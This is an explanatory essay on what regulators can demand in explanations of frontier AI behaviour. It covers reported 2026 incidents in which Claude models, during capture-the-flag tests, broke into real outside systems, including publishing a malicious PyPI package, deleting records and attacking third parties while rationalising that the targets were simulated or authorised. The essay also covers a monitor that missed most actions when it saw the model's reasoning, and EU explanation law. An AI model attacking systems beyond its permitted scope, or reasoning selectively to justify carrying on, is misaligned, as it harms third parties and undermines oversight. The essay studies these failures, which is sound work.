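# What regulators can require to explain a frontier AI model's behaviour when auditors do not hold the model

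## What does it mean to explain an AI model's behaviour, and who asks for it?

Explaining an AI model's behaviour means saying why the model produced a particular output, or why it behaves as it does in general. This is hard for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because nobody writes their behaviour down as rules. Instead, training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights and the code that runs them determine what the model does, but a developer can have all of them and still not know why the model did a given thing. People harmed by an AI system, and the regulators, courts and auditors who take up such cases, usually have to seek an explanation without even having the weights, because most leading developers keep them secret.

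In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one example of how a model's behaviour can be explained. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains four cases that year in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, tests in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environments, which an outside partner had built, left the models connected to the internet.

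The case that worried the company most involved Claude Mythos 5. During the exercise, the model read that a user at the fictional target would install a software package whose name nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It registered the name and published malicious code under it. This took most of the session. The model tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to buy one, and finally found a disposable email address that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package within the hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

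The other three were less elaborate. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name, downloaded the real company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down, and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It then attacked a third party.

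The September explanation revised one that Anthropic had given for three of the incidents on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). On that view, the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, and the main evidence was that they repeatedly wrote that they believed it. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The misconfiguration was still the immediate cause, but the company now also named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they read evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow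 pursuit of a task.

### Four things that people call an explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least four different things here, and it is easy to ask for one and receive another.

**The reasons given for a decision.** Frontier models typically write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can also interrupt a transcript and question the model. Mythos 5's stated reason was that the internet it had reached was simulated. At one point it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but it rejected that idea one step later. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, and its stated reason was that it had permission. In one exchange it put the probability that it was authorised at 95 per cent. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model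 conceded every time that it did not.

**The cause of one output.** Something is a cause of an output if changing it would have changed the output. Anthropic's researchers looked for causes by resampling, which meant editing a transcript, rerunning the model from that point, and checking whether it acted differently. Opus 4.7's stated reason held up fairly well under this test. Without edits, the model engaged the real company's system in about 69 per cent of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company was real made almost no difference (67 per cent), but a banner forbidding access cut the figure to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

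Mythos 5's reason, its supposed belief that it was in a simulation, did much worse when tested. Adding stronger signs of a real internet just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent of reruns either way. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The supposed belief therefore played some part, but much less than the company had assumed in July. Momentum also seems to have mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing in the text, but only 40 per cent when three turns of the model's own activity followed it.

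In July the company was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped on its own. Resampling also weakened this evidence, because the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from the same point.

**A general account of the mechanism** would explain how the model weighs signs that its surroundings are real, for any input, and which internal computations do this. Anthropic does not offer one. The term "biased reasoning" describes a pattern in behaviour without explaining what produces it. The company does have some evidence about the model's internals from a tool called a natural language autoencoder. The tool turns activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, into a paragraph of ordinary prose. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these the tool's output contained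 a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's prose can include fabrications.

A record of how the developer built a model can help explain its behaviour. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and that rewarded only accepting failure. The version trained without those tasks scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now considers dropping the tasks a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, a branch of the model that trained on more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the chosen version. The company still could not find a single root cause. Even so, this training history is probably the most useful part of the assessment for anyone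 who wants to prevent a repeat, and questioning the model would not have revealed it.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, and completely faithful if it matches on every input it covers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a similar notion, explanation accuracy, which requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes that wording and cites research in which language models' justifications for their own decisions tended not to be faithful to their actual reasoning.

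Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one output or for the model's behaviour on a small range of inputs, while a global explanation accounts for its behaviour on all inputs.

Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from one district and accepts everyone else. Most people in that district have low incomes, and few people elsewhere do. The bank tells a refused applicant that her income was too low. That explanation is false, because the model would still refuse her if she had a higher income and the same address. But it is short and sensible, and it fits nearly every decision anyone has seen. "She lives in that district" would be a faithful local explanation. The rule itself is a completely faithful global explanation because this imaginary model has only one rule, whereas a frontier model has no such rule.

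The July account of Mythos 5 went wrong in much the same way as the bank's letter. It fitted what the model wrote, but proved wrong when someone changed the evidence and watched what the model did. It is a little surprising that Anthropic still places most trust in the chain of thought and in answers to follow-up questions. Its reason is that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, while resampling and readings of activations are sensitive to how they are set up. That is a fair point about the newer methods, but it doesn't make what a model says about itself more reliable.

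### What different kinds of access allow

Exposing the bank's false explanation requires only that someone can submit an altered form. Other checks need more access. The table lists the kinds of auditor access that Casper and colleagues distinguish, with small changes. An auditor here is any outside party that checks a developer's claims or tests its model. Gradients are measures of how a small change in each internal value would change the output.

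| Access | What the auditor gets | One thing the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs, with nothing inside the model visible | Change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal quantities, such as output probabilities or selected activations | Use the probabilities to steer a search for inputs that make the model fail |
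| White-box | Can examine activations and gradients and modify the model, with or without a copy of the weights | Train the model further on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability lies dormant |
| Outside-the-box information | Documents, data, code, logs and internal test results | Trace a fault to a decision in training |

Auditors can, at least in principle, examine a secret model closely without possessing it. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors run whatever analyses they like on the developer's own servers but cannot copy the weights.

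They argue for going beyond black-box access because a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that none does. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A black-box auditor can collect any number of conversations in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike, but the next one may be different. A white-box auditor can test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike, though the methods are still imperfect.

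In the Claude case, an outsider who had the transcripts and could rerun the models from partway through them could have repeated much of the resampling. But reading the activations requires white-box access, and the history of the two versions of Mythos 5 is in the company's own files.

### Who asks, and for what

The security company whose database Mythos 5 entered and a person turned down by a bank's model both need to know only why this happened to them and what they can do about it. A local explanation is enough for either, if it is faithful and plain enough to act on. Some legal systems give people a claim to one.

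A court has to assign responsibility, which in these incidents might mean dividing it among the company that ran the tests, the partner that built the environments, and whoever decided how to train the model. The court needs to know what caused the behaviour more than the mechanism behind it, and it needs evidence that the other side can test. Casper and colleagues note that liability rules may oblige a company to disclose evidence for that purpose.

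Regulators and legislators care more about future cases than past ones. The US Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents on 30 September 2026. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told the subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

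Observing a model will not always answer a regulator's question, such as whether a developer has fixed a fault. When Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag scenario as a true simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The company suspects that better training explains the improvement, but a model may also behave differently simply because it can tell it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in a test that, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), deliberately allowed internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and the company disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised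 the test.

Auditors need the means to check an explanation more than they need the explanation itself. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind an incident and how training and deployment gave rise to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further on access. It calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, on the grounds that some recent failures arose long before there was a finished model to test.

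Developers have reasons to refuse. A leak could reveal trade secrets, and a stolen model could be used to do harm, especially since further training on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's safety measures, as Casper and colleagues point out. Auditors are also targets. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

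Some of the reluctance is self-interested, however. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They also suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak know-how, because AI companies often hire from one another.

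### The difficulty for an outsider

The company's short explanation, "It thought it was in a simulation", misled the company itself. The long technical document that replaced it covers a handful of transcripts and still does not establish why Mythos 5 in particular reasoned as it did. An explanation that was faithful on every input might be far too long for anyone to read.

An outsider also cannot easily tell a good account from a bad one. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check what the model wrote, but the transcript does not include the activations or the training comparison. Even the full transcript can mislead a reader. When Anthropic ran one of its own monitoring systems, also built on a Claude model, over the incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.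 When the reasoning was removed, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

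## Does the law give people a right to an explanation, and what must it contain?

In the European Union, some people have a legal right to an explanation. A loan applicant whom a bank's model rejects will often have one, but the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered does not, because these rules protect individuals about whom someone has made a decision. Most of the law comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right, and the EU's highest court settled the main point only in February 2025. The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, but it is hard to say whether it applies yet.

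### The text of the GDPR

The GDPR places duties on "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use someone's personal data. Four parts of it matter here.

| Provision | When it matters | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When a controller obtains personal data, from the person or from someone else | Notice of any automated decision-making, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
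| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks | The same information |
| Article 22 | When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | A ban in principle, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision |
| Recital 71 | When a court interprets Article 22 | The same safeguards, plus a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" |

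In the GDPR, only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision. Recitals are part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the binding articles but creates no duties. The articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean information about how the system works in general or about why it refused a particular person.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

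The argument over a right to explanation began two years before the GDPR took effect, when Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told technical readers that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask why an algorithm had made a decision. They wrote little about the legal basis for this right and more about what an explanation must contain. They thought an adequate explanation must at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions, so that someone could find out which features matter most, or whether belonging to a minority makes a loan less likely. They also saw that no disclosure rule can fix a model that calculates in a way that does not match how people reason, which may remain a problem even when a company describes its methods openly and in plain language. They asked what hope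 there was of explaining the weights of a deep neural network.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR does not create such a right. They said Recital 71 could not create one because the EU's court had held in 1989 that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be one. The right's omission from Article 22 also looked deliberate, because the European Parliament's draft had put it in the binding article, the Council had suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council.

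Wachter and colleagues then considered the articles on information. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to give notice when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 could support a right to an explanation because a person can invoke it after a decision. But its wording is identical, the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to future effects, and most countries had read the equivalent right in the EU's 1995 data protection law as covering only a system's general workings. They concluded that people had a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works, but no right to learn why it had decided their own case.

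Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that a description of how a system works is already one kind of explanation. They feared that the first company sued under these provisions would cite the earlier paper's title and ignore its concessions. On the drafting history, they pointed out that negotiators reject proposals for many reasons, and may have left explanations out of Article 22 because Articles 12 to 15 already covered them. The 1995 law had promised only "knowledge of the logic involved", so they argued that the new word "meaningful" should add something to that requirement. They took it to mean that the information must make sense to the person concerned, who is probably not an expert, and be sufficient for her to use her other rights. Someone who suspects discrimination, for example, should learn enough to judge whether she has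 a claim.

Their more technical argument was that explaining a system cannot be separated from explaining a decision. Most models are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output, so anyone who fully understands such a model can work out what it will do with a given person's data, even before it makes the decision.

That is true of a complete explanation, but neither side thought that the GDPR required one. A partial explanation can describe a system fairly well and still tell an unusual applicant nothing about her own case. Selbst and Powles recognised this problem and answered that such an explanation would not be meaningful to her. Their argument therefore rests mainly on the test of usefulness, which is also its more persuasive part. At least one court soon took a similar view. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court relied on Article 15 to require the ride-hailing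 company Ola to explain the logic of an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022).

### Would an explanation help?

Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm*, worried instead that people might win the right and gain little from it. It was unclear when anyone could invoke it, and the explanations that computer scientists knew how to produce might not be the "meaningful information" the law requires. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the law gives information to individuals who have neither the time nor the expertise to use it. Their follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), calls Article 22 and Recital 71 a "strange mishmash of texts" that countries might interpret differently.

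Edwards and Veale hoped for more from other parts of the GDPR than from a right to explanation. These included certification and the impact assessments that organisations must carry out before risky uses of data. Experience with the 1995 law supports their doubts. It also had a provision on automated decisions, which was hardly used in practice, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). Edwards and Veale still saw some value in explanations, according to Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR*. They saw most promise in explaining one person's case rather than the whole model, and thought that auditors could learn a good deal by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs.

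Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, replied that the GDPR sets up a system of accountability for algorithms that includes the right to an explanation, and that the dispute over that right had obscured the rest. On this reading, nobody has to choose between individual explanations and wider oversight. She has also described Article 22 as "a version of algorithmic due process", since it gives people a chance to be heard. Her view seems the more sensible one, because a regulator can look for patterns across thousands of decisions but may never hear of a case unless the person affected has learned enough to complain.

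The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to an explanation on moral grounds that do not depend on the wording of the GDPR. People live under institutions they cannot easily leave, and they need to be able to look after their own interests within them, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. For example, someone choosing what to study needs a rough idea of what employers' systems reward, while someone those systems have rejected needs to know enough to spot a mistake or an unfair rule and hold someone accountable for it.

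Other philosophers doubt that a general right to explanation is the way to achieve this. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's (2025) summary of their paper. Elanor Taylor's *Explanation and the right to explanation* argues that even the designers of these AI systems typically do not understand how they operate, so the explanations that people have good moral reasons to want may be very hard to extract. Vredenburgh's defence can withstand much of this criticism, because people can advocate for themselves without a complete account of a model, though the account must be true at least about the things they could change or challenge.

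### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, recommends telling a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result, without explaining the model's internals. This is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it if she has grounds to, and get a better result next time.

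Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50 under this rule, with money in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income + 5 × years in current job − 4 × debt − 10 if the applicant lives in a certain district

An applicant from that district earns €40,000, has been in her job for two years and owes €10,000. Her score is 80 + 10 − 40 − 10 = 40, so the bank refuses her. Any one of the changes below would have raised her score to exactly 50. The bank can find these changes just by submitting altered applications and checking the results.

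| Change | Typical variation among applicants | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €45,000 | €20,000 | 0.25 |
| Owe €7,500 | €5,000 | 0.5 |
| Two more years in the job | 4 years | 0.5 |
| Live outside the district | No obvious measure | Depends on the bank's choice |

The method looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. If x is her application and f is the scoring rule, it searches for the altered application x′ closest to x for which f(x′) ≥ 50. Somebody must decide how to compare euros with years. One way, close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggest, is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies, as in the last column. Using that measure, the bank tells her she would have got the loan with an income of €45,000.

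This is true, but believing it might still leave her worse off. If she finds a new job at €45,000, her years in the job fall to zero and her score stays at 40 (90 + 0 − 40 − 10). She also never learns that her address lowered her score by ten points, which is probably the fact she would most want to contest. German law, for instance, prohibits scores based on address data alone and requires a company to tell people before it uses their addresses.

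A counterfactual can accurately describe one change that would alter the decision but omit every other reason for it. The bank also chooses how to measure distance, so it can influence which true statement the applicant hears, and a dishonest bank might manipulate the explanation itself. Giving several counterfactuals would help. A rule could also require the bank to test particular features, such as the address, even if changing them is not the nearest change.

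### What the EU's highest court decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has dealt with these provisions in two cases about credit scores. In the earlier one, a lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but it refused to name the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

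In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it "generally does not have" the information.

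The judgment makes Article 22 harder to avoid, because a company cannot safely call its score mere preparation for a decision when the companies using it treat it as final. It leaves open how strongly a bank must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, since the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A bank whose staff often overrule the score might fall outside the provision.

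The later case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm went to court, claiming a trade secret. In October 2019 a court held that the firm had broken the GDPR because it had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna refused on the ground that the firm had already done enough, although it had given her nothing new since the ruling.

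The next court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. According to the expert, she needed, among other things, the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether its information was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the firm had given her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

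On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it reached. This settled the main dispute broadly in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court found the right in Article 15, where Selbst and Powles had looked for it, and used Recital 71 only to interpret the article. It also adopted much the same test of usefulness as theirs, reasoning that people cannot contest a decision if they cannot understand the reasons for it.

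A controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and intelligibly, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not use them. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how.

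The CJEU framed the question as whether CK could demand an "exhaustive" explanation. Its ruling requires relevant information about what the firm actually did, but does not repeat the word "exhaustive". The best reading is that the GDPR requires an explanation to be short and true, but not complete. This matters for large models because a regulator who insisted on both brevity and completeness might be asking for something impossible.

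If the controller believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The authorities' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, and courts can limit who sees confidential papers.

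Some critics regard the outcome as a Pyrrhic victory for people in CK's position, and they have a point. Her dispute was over a €10 phone contract. She won in Austria in 2019, waited more than five years for the CJEU, and then had to return to the court in Vienna. The ruling also does not give her the data that the expert thought she needed to check the firm's account. If the firm claims secrecy, only an official may get to see the important part. But an official with the formula and other people's scores could find out whether an explanation is true, which CK could hardly have done alone. The value of this will depend on whether the authorities have the skill and time to check.

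### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own right to an explanation in Article 86. A person affected by a decision can claim an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The article does not require the company that built the system to give that person an explanation.

The right in Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from the "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex covers uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. It includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, as the industry body Leaseurope notes. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand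 a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right does not require the decision to be solely automated. A jobseeker can use it even if a recruiter read the AI system's ranking and then made the decision herself. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it is probably most useful when a human had real influence over the decision and the GDPR provides no such right.

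It is unclear when *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that delays parts of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says the new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027. Another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the general date of 2 August 2026 stands and that the package postpones only certain obligations and categories of system.

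On a literal reading, Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the delay in the European Commission's original proposal as applying to Chapter III of the Act, which contains the duties of those who build and use high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies.

The literal reading seems better, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list is already published. But a deployer could object that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so no system is legally "high-risk" until those rules apply. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives this objection some support, since it describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework" for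 high-risk systems. The point is arguable, so the date is not certain.

Even if the right already applies, people may find it hard to use. For now, a jobseeker may have a right to ask about an AI system that nobody has to tell her about. The Act obliges deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but that duty is in Chapter III, and the Commission proposed delaying it too, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

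### When the decision-maker did not build the model

In the CJEU's two cases, the companies calculated the scores themselves. Suppose instead that a lender sends each application, with written instructions, to a frontier model over the internet, and that the lender's staff almost always follow the model's recommendation.

The recommendation probably counts as an automated decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, but it is less clear that the judgment helps the applicant get an explanation. The CJEU avoided a gap in legal protection by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had scored OQ and knew how it had done so. A developer that rents out a general-purpose model has usually not set out to score anyone. It is ordinarily a "processor", which handles data on the lender's behalf, while the lender remains the controller. The duty then falls on the lender, which "generally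 does not have" the information. The position would be different if another firm had built a credit-scoring product on the model and sold the scores, because that firm's role would be much closer to SCHUFA's.

The lender can still explain quite a lot. It knows what data it sent, what instructions it wrote and what its staff did with the answer. It can also change the income or address in an application and resubmit it to the model, which requires only black-box access. For a simple refusal, this information might well satisfy the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

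The law requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", and a model's stated reasons for recommending a refusal may not be those, as the Mythos 5 case showed. Asking the model for its reasons and forwarding them would be easier, and the applicant would get a concise, intelligible and probably convincing answer. But a lender that does this without testing the reasons risks telling the applicant something false.

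A further problem is that language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. Suppose the model recommends refusing an applicant in 70 of 100 runs, and in 35 of 100 once her income is €5,000 higher. The lender cannot correctly tell her that she would have got the loan with the higher income, only that her chances would have been better. Selbst and Powles assumed that models are deterministic, though they allowed in a footnote that randomised ones might come into use. They thought that in such a system there is nothing to explain beyond the odds. That may be logically right, but an applicant who learns that her refusal depended partly on chance has a rather good reason to contest it.

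The lender can reduce the randomness if the developer's service allows it. It also needs to record which version of the model it used and what it sent, because a test on a later version may reveal nothing about the original decision. If the developer has withdrawn the old version, the lender may no longer be able to test the decision.

The procedure for trade secrets also fits this situation badly, because it requires the controller, here the lender, to give the disputed information to an authority or a court, and the lender has never had the model's weights or training records. The GDPR lets authorities demand information from processors as well as controllers, so an authority might go directly to the developer. But even the developer may not know why its model treats one applicant differently from another.

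Article 86 is easier to apply when the lender does not hold the model. A lender can describe the role of the AI system without knowing its internals, and can often give the main elements of the decision if its staff weighed the recommendation against other evidence. If they simply accepted it, the main elements are inside the model and the lender faces the same problem as before. A lender that adapts a general-purpose system to credit scoring may also take on the duties that the Act imposes on the builder of a high-risk system, but those duties fall under Chapter III and do not apply until December 2027.

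None of this excuses a lender that cannot explain its decisions. Selbst and Powles accepted in 2017 that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, nobody can lawfully use that technology for that purpose. The lender would have to use a simpler model or let its staff make the decision.

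## How long must a completely faithful explanation be?

The EU's highest court asked for explanations that are short and true but not necessarily complete, which was probably wise. Two recent mathematical papers argue that a completely faithful explanation of a capable model, one that matches it on every input, would be too long for anyone to read. Both measure length using Kolmogorov complexity, a concept from the 1960s. Their central proofs are correct, but they support weaker conclusions about regulation than the papers suggest.

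### Kolmogorov complexity

A one-line program can print a string of a million binary digits that repeats 01 from start to end. If each digit instead records a coin toss, almost certainly no program that prints the string is much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) explains that the choice of programming language matters little for long strings. A program that translates one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant. For a short string, though, that constant can be larger than the rest of the string's complexity.

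Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be compressed much. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

A reader may learn little from a short program. The digits of π look patternless, yet a few lines of code can print any number of them. Also, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Compressing a file gives an upper bound on its complexity, but in general nobody can tell whether a better compression exists.

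### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function, a rule that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is a second function that approximates the first and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures the complexity of each function by the length of the shortest program that computes it.

Suppose people can understand explanations of up to k bits. There is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of at most k bits. Each computes at most one function, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have a complete explanation that short.

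There are far fewer short explanations than possible models. Suppose a model takes twenty yes-or-no facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. There are 1,048,576 possible combinations of facts, so a full table of the model's decisions takes 1,048,576 bits, and there are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. A page of 3,000 characters, at seven bits each, holds 21,000 bits. Fewer than 2^21,001 of the possible models, a negligible fraction, therefore have a complete explanation that fits on a page.

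The main theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity and doesn't need this count. If an explanation matched the model on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the model could not be more complex than its explanation. An explanation that is simpler than the model by more than a small constant must therefore differ from it on at least one input. The count shows that most possible models are complex enough for the theorem to rule out a short, completely faithful explanation.

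### How wrong it must be

One wrong input might not matter. A regulator would want to know how large the error must be, and here Rao's results are weaker.

His general bound concerns the worst case. If the explanation is too simple, its output differs from the model's on at least one input, by at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that answers yes or no, this means only that the explanation gives a different answer from the model for at least one applicant. The bound is the same whether the explanation is ten bits too short or ten billion. If outputs can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, as many scores can, the bound is zero.

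Rao also states a theorem about a random table of yes-or-no answers, that any explanation noticeably shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because someone could copy 60 per cent of the table and answer "yes" for everything else, which would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40 per cent, or roughly 20 per cent of all inputs. Rao's counting argument does work for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length, so random behaviour does resist short explanations.

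For smooth functions, whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, he describes how to build an explanation of any desired accuracy by cutting the range of each input into slices, which divides the space of inputs into boxes, and recording one output for each box. Ten slices per input produce 1,000 boxes for three inputs and 10^20 for twenty. The explanation's length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which is discouraging for anyone trying to explain models that read thousands of words at a time.

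But the boxes give only an upper limit on how long an explanation must be. The bank's scoring rule in the last section was also smooth, yet it fitted on one line. Rao states a matching lower bound for every smooth function, but this cannot be right, because a function that always gives the same output is smooth and needs only a very short explanation.

Two of his results are more encouraging. The first is that explanations get shorter when real inputs vary less than they could. If a model's inputs have 1,000 dimensions but the real data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the explanation's length falls from 1,000 to ten.

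The other is that a local explanation can be much shorter than a global one. Rao claims that its length grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood it covers. He fully proves this only for neighbourhoods so small that the model's output barely changes within them, so one number is enough to explain it. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the space into small regions and assumes that a short program can supply the right output for each, without showing where the program would get those outputs.

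Even an explanation that is proved accurate can be useless to the applicant who asked for it. "The model refuses applicants who are almost identical to you" is short and accurate, but she cannot act on it. She would learn more from an explanation that also covered applicants the model accepts.

An explanation's average error does not count mistakes on inputs that never occur in the test data. For example, a model might behave in a complicated way whenever a message contains a secret phrase. If no message in the test data contains the phrase, an explanation that leaves out this behaviour can be simpler than the model and still have an average error of zero. Rao's argument that a simpler explanation must also have an average error above zero fails in such cases.

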